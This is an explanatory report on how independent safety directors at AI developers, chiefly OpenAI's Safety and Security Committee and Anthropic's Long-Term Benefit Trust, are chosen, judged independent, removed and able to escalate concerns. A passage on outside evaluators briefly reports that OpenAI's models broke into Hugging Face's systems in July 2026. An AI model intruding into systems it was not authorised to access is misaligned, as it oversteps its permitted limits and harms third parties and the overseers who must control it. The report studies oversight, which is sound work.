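# Independent safety directors at AI developers: appointment, pay, legal protection and escalation

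## Who safety directors are and where they sit

A safety director oversees safety at a company that develops artificial intelligence but is not one of its employees or managers. The director sits on the company's board, on a committee of a board that controls the company, or on a trust that elects the company's directors. The work is part-time. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Vas Narasimhan sits on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and runs the drug company Novartis.

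When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it explained why it wanted such people. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public cannot, because it has no contract with the company. Ordinary corporate governance serves people without contracts less well as more of a company's harms and benefits fall on them. Anthropic expected AI to produce such effects on an unprecedented scale, up to "fundamental threats to humanity".

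### Boards, directors and duties

The shareholders of an ordinary company elect a board of directors. The board chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Some directors are also executives. An outside director has no job in the company, and "independent" usually means an outside director whom the board also judges to be free of compromising ties.

Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees, which are small groups of directors. Each committee covers one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. Some committees can make decisions themselves, while others can only make recommendations to the full board. A board observer may attend meetings and read the board papers but has no vote.

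Every director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the organisation they serve. They must put its interests before their own and get the relevant information before making decisions. In an ordinary company these duties favour the shareholders, who, as Anthropic pointed out, are the only people who can elect, remove or sue directors. Companies also often pay directors in shares, which gives them another reason to favour shareholders. Lawyers disagree about how far a director may favour anyone else.

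The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, as confirmed by the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions on OpenAI's reorganisation. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Humanity is therefore the beneficiary, and Delaware's attorney general represents it in law. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned five days later. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the board could dismiss him only because its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

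A public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's legal designers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the form as a way for a board to pursue profit and mission together. Anthropic acknowledged that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, since shareholders still elect, remove and sue them.

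### A failed test, a week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next Monday. Today its staff tell the safety committee that the model failed a test because, with the right prompting, it gives a novice usable help towards a biological weapon. The managers have a fix and think it will work. They want to keep the release date because a competitor is about to launch. The committee has a short briefing paper and time for perhaps two meetings.

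The company's charter partly determines what the directors may consider. At Anthropic, as at most PBCs, they can weigh the revenue lost through a delay against the danger to the public. The directors of OpenAI's PBC cannot do this on safety and security matters, because the California memorandum requires them to consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The scope of this rule is uncertain because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance by staff of two advocacy groups, criticized this omission. A failed bioweapons test would surely count, but a decision to shorten the testing schedule for every future model might be easier to describe as ordinary business.

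### Three kinds of seat

A director on the company's own board is closest to the decision. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan to its board. He can question the chief executive directly and vote on the board's decisions. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee had two members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. Such a director also shares responsibility for everything else the company does, including its revenue.

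OpenAI's safety directors sit one level above the PBC, on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has authority to halt a release. After the failed test, SSC members could stop the launch, and they would owe their duty only to the mission. But they would have the difficulty of working at a distance, since the models, the test results and nearly all the people who understand them are in the PBC.

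Trustees are even further from the launch decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but it has no vote on a launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted from the listing documents that the trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly. A trustee who heard about the failed test could argue with the directors and, if they ignored the argument, help to replace them later. This gives the trust serious power over the company's direction, but replacing directors would probably take too long to meet a seven-day deadline. The trust also has a right to advance notice of some corporate actions, which Anthropic described as those that could significantly alter the company or its business, but a routine model release would be unlikely to qualify.

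### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC was much weaker at first, with no power to decide anything alone. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, shortly after starting to train a new frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June when he became a director. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards before making recommendations to the full board. The reviewers included the chief executive and the staff who ran the safeguards.

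On the SSC's own recommendation, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board under Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the change on 16 September. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members. The new committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Nakasone had led US Cyber Command. Only Kolter was a machine-learning researcher by profession. Company leadership would still brief the members on each major model, though OpenAI also promised them regular contact with its safety and security teams.

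OpenAI had proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The SSC, as a committee of the nonprofit, would have had little to oversee. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI settled on a PBC under the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 both states agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The SSC had to remain a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair had to stay off the PBC's board, but could attend all of that board's meetings as an observer and receive the same papers as its directors, plus any other information they received on safety and security.

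Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). That seems right, but the agreements also made those powers harder to take away. Until then, the SSC's authority rested on a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Now the nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before making any material change to it, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent.

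The two boards overlap more than the structure suggests. Not For Private Gain found that, ten months after the reorganisation, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The others had a duty to the mission in one role and, outside safety and security, a duty to balance it against profit in the other. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced in September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

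### Anthropic's trust and board

Christiano had already held a different kind of role, as one of the first five trustees at Anthropic. The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic's founders and early investors wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into their financing documents. The company revised the design over the next two years, and in 2023 it amended its charter to create the Class T shares and gave them to the trust. Legally, it is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

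Trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their own successors. The first group included the heads of the RAND Corporation and two global-health organisations. The trust was to choose a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It expected the trustees to stay out of daily business and focus on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that the company's leaders had reason to test for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

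The trustees' backgrounds have since moved away from AI research. Later appointments include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who chairs the Hewlett Foundation. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The commentator thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The appointments give him some support. Whether this matters depends on the trustees' duties, because experience running large institutions helps with choosing directors but much less with judging whether a fix to a dangerous model will hold.

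In October 2026 Anthropic publicly filed plans for a stock-market listing. According to NDTV Profit, under the share structure in that filing, public shareholders cannot vote out the directors the trust elects, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. However, Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

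### Staff, evaluators and advisers

Several other people would probably have handled the failed test before a safety director heard of it, starting with the employees who ran it. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Such staff know far more about a model than any part-time director, but they work for the managers who want to launch it.

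Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or investigate its accidents. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the models' behaviour. Evaluators can embarrass a company with their findings, and a developer may promise to wait for their results, but they have no vote on what the developer does next.

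Advisers have even less formal standing. When OpenAI formed the SSC, it also arranged to consult two former government officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, who did not become members. Some companies set up an advisory council, often unpaid, whose opinions managers are free to ignore. The difference between an adviser and a safety director can be small. Anthropic's trustees also spend part of their time advising the company's leaders, and without the Class T shares they would be an advisory council.

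### What the failed test would put to each of them

Legal authority to act on the failed test would not settle whether a safety director used it. Much would depend on the person's circumstances:

- Who chose the members? A chief executive who picked them may have picked people inclined to trust the managers' fix.
- Who can remove them, and how quickly? A member who forces a delay this week may want to know whether the seat will still be there for the next model.
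- What do they stand to lose? Fees and shares are the obvious things, but a lawsuit or a damaged reputation could cost more, and some directors run businesses that deal with the developer.
- What do they know? The committee in the example heard about the failure. It might have received a summary that called the result "within expected limits", or nothing at all. Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the SSC has any dedicated staff to look into such things on its behalf.
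- Whom may they tell? Taking a concern to someone with more power to act on it, such as the full board, a regulator or the public, is known as escalation, and a director's duty of confidentiality can stand in the way. In late 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He gave an answer in May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman: the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

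## What makes a director independent

Companies call most of their outside directors independent, but the word has at least three meanings. A director can be independent of management, meaning that the chief executive is not the director's boss, relative or source of income. A director can be independent of the company's financial success, meaning that the director gains nothing when a model sells well. Or a director can be independent of the board under oversight, meaning that the director had no part in the decisions that a safety committee reviews. A director can easily have one kind of independence and lack the others. For example, a retired banker who never worked for the developer and owns a large block of its shares is independent of management but loses money when a launch is delayed.

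### Nasdaq's test

Independence from management has the most detailed rules. Nasdaq, the stock exchange Anthropic chose for its listing, defines an independent director as someone who is not an executive or employee and who has no relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent judgement. The board decides, but some facts disqualify a director whatever the board thinks. The main ones are:

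- The company employed the director at any time in the past three years.
- The company paid the director or a close relative more than $120,000 in any twelve months of the past three years, not counting board fees and a few other items.
- A close relative was an executive of the company in that period.
- The director is an executive, partner or controlling shareholder of a firm that does a lot of business with the company. The limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue for the year or $200,000, whichever is more, and it covers the current year and the past three.

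The limit on business dealings matters a good deal for AI developers because so many firms buy from them. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that both banks are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Nasdaq's rules do not bind OpenAI, because it has no listed shares, but both directors would probably pass Nasdaq's independence test. If OpenAI took in $20 billion a year, a bank could pay it up to $1 billion a year and the bank's chief executive could still count as independent.

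The limit also misses a buyer's reliance on the seller's product, because it covers only the seller's reliance on the buyer's money. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. A delayed model release or a price rise could hurt Poe badly even if its payments are a tiny share of OpenAI's revenue.

Customers don't necessarily want reckless launches. A bank would suffer if a model helped criminals break into its systems, and Vince may have more reason than most directors to fear that. But a customer's interests will match the public's on only some safety questions.

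Under Nasdaq's independence test, owning shares does not disqualify a director. The test is meant to find directors who will protect shareholders from managers, and a director who owns shares has a reason to do so. But a safety director may have to protect the public from a decision that both managers and shareholders like, and the test was not meant to find people suited to that.

Nasdaq also exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, from some of its requirements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as one. The Standard traced this status to the trust's power over the board, and reported that Anthropic was using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. So the trust, which exists to make the board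 more independent, has also freed the company from an ordinary independence rule. OpenAI accepted a stricter condition in its agreement with the California Attorney General, which requires the PBC to have audit, pay and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors, although Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees exist.

### Delaware's test

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts look beyond employment and payments when they judge a director's independence. The best-known example is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Shareholders had accused the software company's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of insider trading. Oracle's board appointed two directors to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Both were Stanford professors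 who had joined the board after the trades. They recommended dropping the case.

The court refused to accept their recommendation. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the two investigators. Another was an alumnus who had steered millions of dollars to Stanford. Ellison had given the university millions and had talked about giving far more. The investigators were tenured, so nobody could easily punish them for an unwelcome answer. But the judge, Leo Strine, reasoned that friendship, gratitude and loyalty to an institution influence people, as money does, and that the two had not shown they were free of those influences.

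The same pattern is easy to find in AI. A professor who is asked to stop a launch may have former students at the developer, colleagues who depend on its research grants, and a department that hopes for its donations. None of these ties would automatically disqualify the professor as an independent director under Nasdaq's rules.

*Oracle*, however, is at the strict end of Delaware law. The two professors had to prove their own independence because the board had given them the power to end a lawsuit. Usually the shareholder who sues has to prove that a director is not independent. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), which concerned Martha Stewart's company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that friendship and moving in the same social circles were not enough to prove this.

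In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it even harder for shareholders to challenge a director's independence. A new statute defines a disinterested director as one who is not a party to a transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction the director is not a party to. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Nomination or election by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence that a director fails to meet the definition. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in 2026 after shareholders challenged it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*.

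The statute gives much more weight to the board's own finding, and so to the exchange's test, despite that test's gaps. A more basic limitation for safety directors is that Delaware courts examine independence only when somebody sues, usually over a deal or a claim in which a particular person stands to gain. A decision to release a model normally involves neither, so a safety committee member could have close ties to the managers who want a launch without a court ever considering those ties.

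### Having no stake in the company

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls the company's trustees "financially disinterested". Anthropic explained the term when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment: trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, do not share in its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. This standard is stricter than Nasdaq's, which allows directors to own shares, but much narrower than Delaware's, because it doesn't cover friendships or the interests of a trustee's employer. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the design balanced a degree of independence against a close working relationship with the company.

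The standard covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. In effect, it also covers the trust itself. Class T shares carry no economic rights, so the trust does not gain financially when Anthropic does.

OpenAI's arrangement is the reverse. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant entitling it to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models. Even an SSC member who owns no shares would serve a charity whose budget for curing diseases depends on the PBC's share price.

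This concern seems real but easy to overstate. The Foundation's duty is to its mission, and a director who released a dangerous model to fund medical research would be making a bad decision even on charitable grounds. The more likely problem is a mild, steady pressure toward release when the evidence about a model is unclear, because a delay visibly harms the Foundation's charitable work and the benefit of delaying may never be visible.

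### Paragraph 15

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires a majority of the directors of OpenAI's PBC to be independent. These directors "will not be employees or members of management" and must have, in the PBC Board's determination, "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment".

Read literally, this standard is demanding because it covers relationships that *could* compromise judgement, while Nasdaq's covers only those that *would* interfere with it. But the PBC's board decides whether its own members meet the standard, and paragraph 15 has no limits like the 5% or $120,000 ones that would prevent a lenient decision.

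Not For Private Gain objected to this in 2025. OpenAI already described as independent some directors whose other companies had dealings with it, and the group feared that the board would read the standard too narrowly. It wanted the attorneys general to scrutinise the board's findings. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15, and listed six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince, they were:

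- Sam Altman, who has investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy;
- Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

The PBC's board had nine members at that point, so it needed five independent ones. It had eight if only employment counts, since Altman was the only manager, and three if every tie on the list counts. The board would lose its independent majority if four of the five outsiders on the list did not count as independent. Whether OpenAI complies therefore depends almost entirely on how its board interprets one phrase.

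Boards of listed companies also decide whether their own members are independent, which is reasonable because the directors know the facts. But a listed company has to publish the names of the directors it considers independent and describe the dealings it took into account. OpenAI doesn't have to, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose both the names and the standard it uses. That seems a modest request, since outsiders can't tell without this information whether the board judged carefully or just reached the conclusion that suited it.

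### Sitting on both boards

Neither Nasdaq nor Delaware has a standard test for whether a director is independent of the board they oversee, perhaps because ordinary companies have only one board. The closest equivalents are two conditions in the California memorandum. The SSC's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, and within a year of the reorganisation at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

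Zico Kolter meets this standard, and Not For Private Gain listed no commercial tie for him. But nearly all his colleagues on the nonprofit board also sit on the company's board. If Kolter pressed for a halt and the committee disagreed, he would have to appeal to those same colleagues.

The three people who joined the SSC with Kolter in 2024 (D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman) sit on both the nonprofit and PBC boards. Not For Private Gain argued that even informed and conscientious directors acting in good faith would struggle to keep the two roles separate. If they ended up loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors would mean little, because they would be using it on themselves.

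OpenAI partly addresses the conflict of serving on two boards. On safety and security, both boards must consider only the mission, so a member of the SSC does not have conflicting legal duties when a model fails a test. The agreement also requires directors with two seats to take annual training on their duties to each board. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives this training together with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps train the directors who oversee it. Directors who sit on the PBC's board will also know more about its plans than outsiders would.

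None of this addresses directors reviewing their own decisions. Suppose the PBC's board approved a launch date and a revenue forecast in March, and in May the SSC learns that the model has failed its bioweapons test. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman would be deciding whether to undo a plan they had voted for. The law can require them to disregard the shareholders, but they would still have to admit that the March decision was wrong, in front of the people who made it with them.

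### Paul Christiano's affiliations

Whether Christiano counts as independent depends on which meaning is used. He led OpenAI's alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He is now a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models.

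He passes the test of independence from management, because he left his job at OpenAI five years before his appointment and Nasdaq's rule covers only the previous three years. The OpenAI Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, which probably makes him the second nonprofit-only director the agreement required. This is slightly uncertain because the agreement refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Not For Private Gain did not read it that way, and had urged OpenAI to appoint a newcomer with relevant expertise.

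Less public information is available about financial independence. Early employees of technology companies often keep shares, and the Foundation did not say in its announcement whether Christiano has any stake in OpenAI.

The announcement mentions a recusal, meaning a promise to stay out of certain decisions, but it applies to his government job. As a government adviser, he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of a model. This protects the government and OpenAI's competitors from an official who also helps to oversee OpenAI. It does not address his history with OpenAI when he sits on the SSC. It also prevents him from evaluating advanced models for the government, which had been a large part of his work there.

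### Whether experts can be independent

Christiano's career illustrates a general argument that a safety committee must choose between expertise and independence:

1. To judge whether an advanced model is safe to release, a committee needs members who understand how developers train and test such models.
2. Few companies build these models, so most people who understand them have worked for a developer, taken its money or made friends among its staff.
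3. Jobs, funding and friendships can bend a person's judgement, often without the person noticing.
4. A committee that chooses members for their expertise will therefore tend to get less independent ones.

There is good evidence that the pool of experts is small and closely connected. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted that at least two of Anthropic's first trustees, including Christiano, had links to effective altruism, a movement close to Anthropic's leaders that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Even the commentators on these arrangements tend to know the people involved. The article's outside expert on the trust, law professor Gillian Hadfield, had advised OpenAI on policy and had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust.

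A director's professional and social ties may not favour the developer. Several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic and said they were more concerned about safety than OpenAI was. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had links to effective altruism. Christiano has ties to two competitors and a government agency, and he publicly criticised the industry's handling of risk when he joined OpenAI's board. A former insider may be harder to mislead than an outsider and no more sympathetic to management. But a director whose ties make them hostile to the developer, or partial to a rival, is not independent either.

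The argument's biggest weakness is the suggestion that a board would become more independent by giving up expertise. OpenAI's board is evidence against this. Most of the ties that Not For Private Gain listed belong to people who run banks, software companies and investment firms, and only Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers by profession. A developer that sells to much of the economy will have commercial links to a large share of the executives whom companies usually recruit as directors.

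Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, and it works well when the conflict is narrow. Vince, for example, can leave the room while OpenAI's board discusses a contract with BNY. Recusal works badly for broad conflicts, because a safety director who stayed out of every decision about OpenAI's models would have nothing left to do.

A cooling-off period, such as Nasdaq's three years, makes a former employee wait before counting as independent. The wait weakens ties to the old job but does not address friendships or retained shares. It also has a drawback in AI, because someone who left a developer three years ago and did not keep up would know little about the models now awaiting release. Christiano kept up through his research and government work, which gave him new affiliations in place of the old one.

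A mixed committee seems the most promising answer. A few members would bring technical knowledge and disclose their ties, and the rest would have no connection to the developer. But the rest may simply defer to the experts on hard questions, which would leave the committee only as independent as those experts. Having its own staff would help, since the committee could hire some of the expertise and have someone check what its expert members told it. Not For Private Gain recommended full-time staff and outside consultants for the SSC. It also hoped the attorneys general would require the SSC to record its reasons when making each important decision, so that they could later check whether its members had considered only the mission.

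## Who appoints safety directors and who can remove them

Someone must appoint even the most independent safety director, and someone can usually remove them. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors hold both powers. At Anthropic, the trustees hold them over most of the company's board, and the seven founders hold them over the rest. These rules matter most in a case like the failed bioweapons test, when a director insists on a delay and others want to replace that director.

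### How OpenAI fills its seats

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors because its founding certificate, included in OpenAI's (2017) registration with California, makes it a non-stock corporation. The existing directors choose new ones. They added Vélez and Vince in July 2026 and Christiano in September, which brought the board to eleven if nobody left in the meantime. California's memorandum gives the state no vote on who joins the board.

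The same eleven people decide who sits on the SSC. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum limits their choice of chair, who must be a director of the Foundation but not of the PBC. It doesn't restrict their choice of other members, most of whom sit on the PBC's board. Paragraph 10 names Kolter as chair on the day the reorganisation closed, but the Foundation did not promise to keep him in the role afterwards.

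Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. This power comes from the PBC's Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Microsoft owned slightly more of the PBC than the Foundation did when the reorganisation closed, but it cannot appoint directors.

Several other rules protect the Class N stock. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell the company or its material assets, or to create other shares that vote on directors (with a narrow exception for acquisitions). Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint. These rules mainly guard against investors and are weaker against the Foundation's own board, which can give up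 the Class N stock under paragraph 2. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock-market listing in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing.

### Whether shareholders can remove OpenAI's directors

Accounts conflict on whether the Foundation alone can remove PBC directors. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes the Foundation's authority to appoint and remove them as exclusive. But the Delaware Department of Justice used the word "sole" only for appointments and listed "the power to remove those Directors" separately. The California memorandum makes the same distinction in paragraph 2, and paragraph 19 again protects only a sole right to appoint.

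The wording is careful because the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors. Not For Private Gain, citing the third paragraph of the charter's Article V, reported that this requires a two-thirds shareholder vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The law firm's summary was wrong to describe the Foundation's power to remove directors as exclusive.

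Investors would need broad agreement to use their power of removal if the Foundation opposed it. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the shareholdings at the close of the reorganisation as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes no, the other shareholders hold 74% and need 66.7%, so nine-tenths of their shares would have to vote for removal. They could not reach that threshold without Microsoft, and with Microsoft they would still need about 84% of the other non-Foundation shares.

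These figures will change as the company issues shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, investors would need about 83% of the remaining shares instead of 90%. That vote would still be difficult to win, and the Foundation would appoint the replacement. The one-third limit is three directors a year on the nine-member board that the PBC had in September 2026.

Not For Private Gain argues that even this limited power weakens the Foundation, because investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. That is possible, but such a vote would be slow and public, so the threat of one is more likely to affect directors than the vote itself. A director who expects Microsoft and the large funds to organise against them may become more cautious long before a vote takes place.

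The group's other worry, that directors with two seats may be loyal mainly to the PBC, seems more serious. In that case the Class N stock would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Elon Musk. Such rights can protect a safety mission or a management team, depending on who votes the shares, and founders often use them to keep control of their companies.

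### The deadline for a second Foundation-only director

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined in September.

His appointment meets Delaware's condition, as summarised by the state's justice department, that the Foundation's board have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. Kolter and Christiano are two such directors.

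California's wording is harder to satisfy because paragraph 14 requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). Christiano counts if "current" means in office when the year ends, but not if it means in office when the parties signed the memorandum, eleven months before he joined.

OpenAI seems to have had the stricter meaning in mind in 2025. It said that all the directors then on the Foundation's board except Kolter would sit on both boards, and that within a year a second director would "transition" to serving on the Foundation's board alone, which only someone with both seats could do. On this reading, one of the seven directors with two seats should have given up the PBC seat, leaving six of the Foundation's eight directors on both boards. Instead, after three appointments, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

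There is a reasonable case for the looser reading, though. Paragraph 14 is presumably meant to ensure that the Foundation has directors who can judge the PBC from outside. A newcomer who never voted on the PBC's plans can do that better than someone who was approving them until last month. The state's attorney general, the only other party to the memorandum, would have to decide whether the difference is worth disputing. It probably isn't, since Christiano also brings technical knowledge that the board lacked.

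### Counting the votes at OpenAI

Suppose Kolter refuses to release the model that failed the bioweapons test, and other directors want it released. They might not need to remove him. The SSC has five members, including Christiano, so if it decides by majority, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who all sit on the PBC's board, could together outvote Kolter, its chair.

If the committee supported Kolter, his opponents would have to go to the Foundation's full board. Six of the eleven votes would probably be enough to remove him as chair, from the committee or from the board. In 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, so a simple majority was enough then. If Kolter and Christiano voted no, six of the other nine directors would have to vote for removal. All nine also sit on the PBC's board, and one of them is Altman, the chief executive who would be asking for the launch.

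The restructuring agreements would make replacing Kolter as chair awkward, because a new chair could not be a PBC director and Christiano is the only other board member who isn't one. Removing Kolter from the board would also leave the Foundation with only one director who does not sit on the PBC board, when Delaware requires two. The majority would have to make Christiano chair, persuade one of its members to give up a PBC seat, or recruit someone new.

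The attorneys general might learn of the change only afterwards. Paragraph 11 requires OpenAI to notify California of material changes to the SSC's authority but not of changes to its membership. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the removal of a chair. Directors who removed Kolter to save a launch date would also breach their duty to the mission. Either state could sue them, but the case would take much longer than the week before the launch.

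If Vince, for example, argued for a delay as a director of the PBC, the same six Foundation directors could remove him, and so could two-thirds of the shareholders. In practice nobody would need to, because eight colleagues could outvote him. A safety director is most at risk of removal when their vote decides the result, or when they chair the committee whose approval the company needs.

### Anthropic's trustees

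Like the Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. They serve one-year terms under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest, but a trustee who annoys the others can also lose the seat within a year, without anyone having to propose a removal or give a reason.

A body that chooses its own members and has no shareholders could drift a long way from its purpose. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, while Anthropic's trust relies on private enforcement. According to an article by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, but the public cannot. The company and its investors would have the least reason to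 sue a trustee for neglecting humanity's interests if the neglect were profitable.

The trustees' power has grown in stages. In late 2023 they elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap. Under the schedule at that time, they would be entitled to a second seat in July 2024 and a third, giving them a majority, that November. The board now has seven seats, and five classes of stock determine who fills them. Anthropic set out the classes in its prospectus:

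| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
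| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry control of the company. According to thezvi, the holders of Anthropic's Class N shares include Google and Amazon, so two of the company's largest investors have no say in electing directors.

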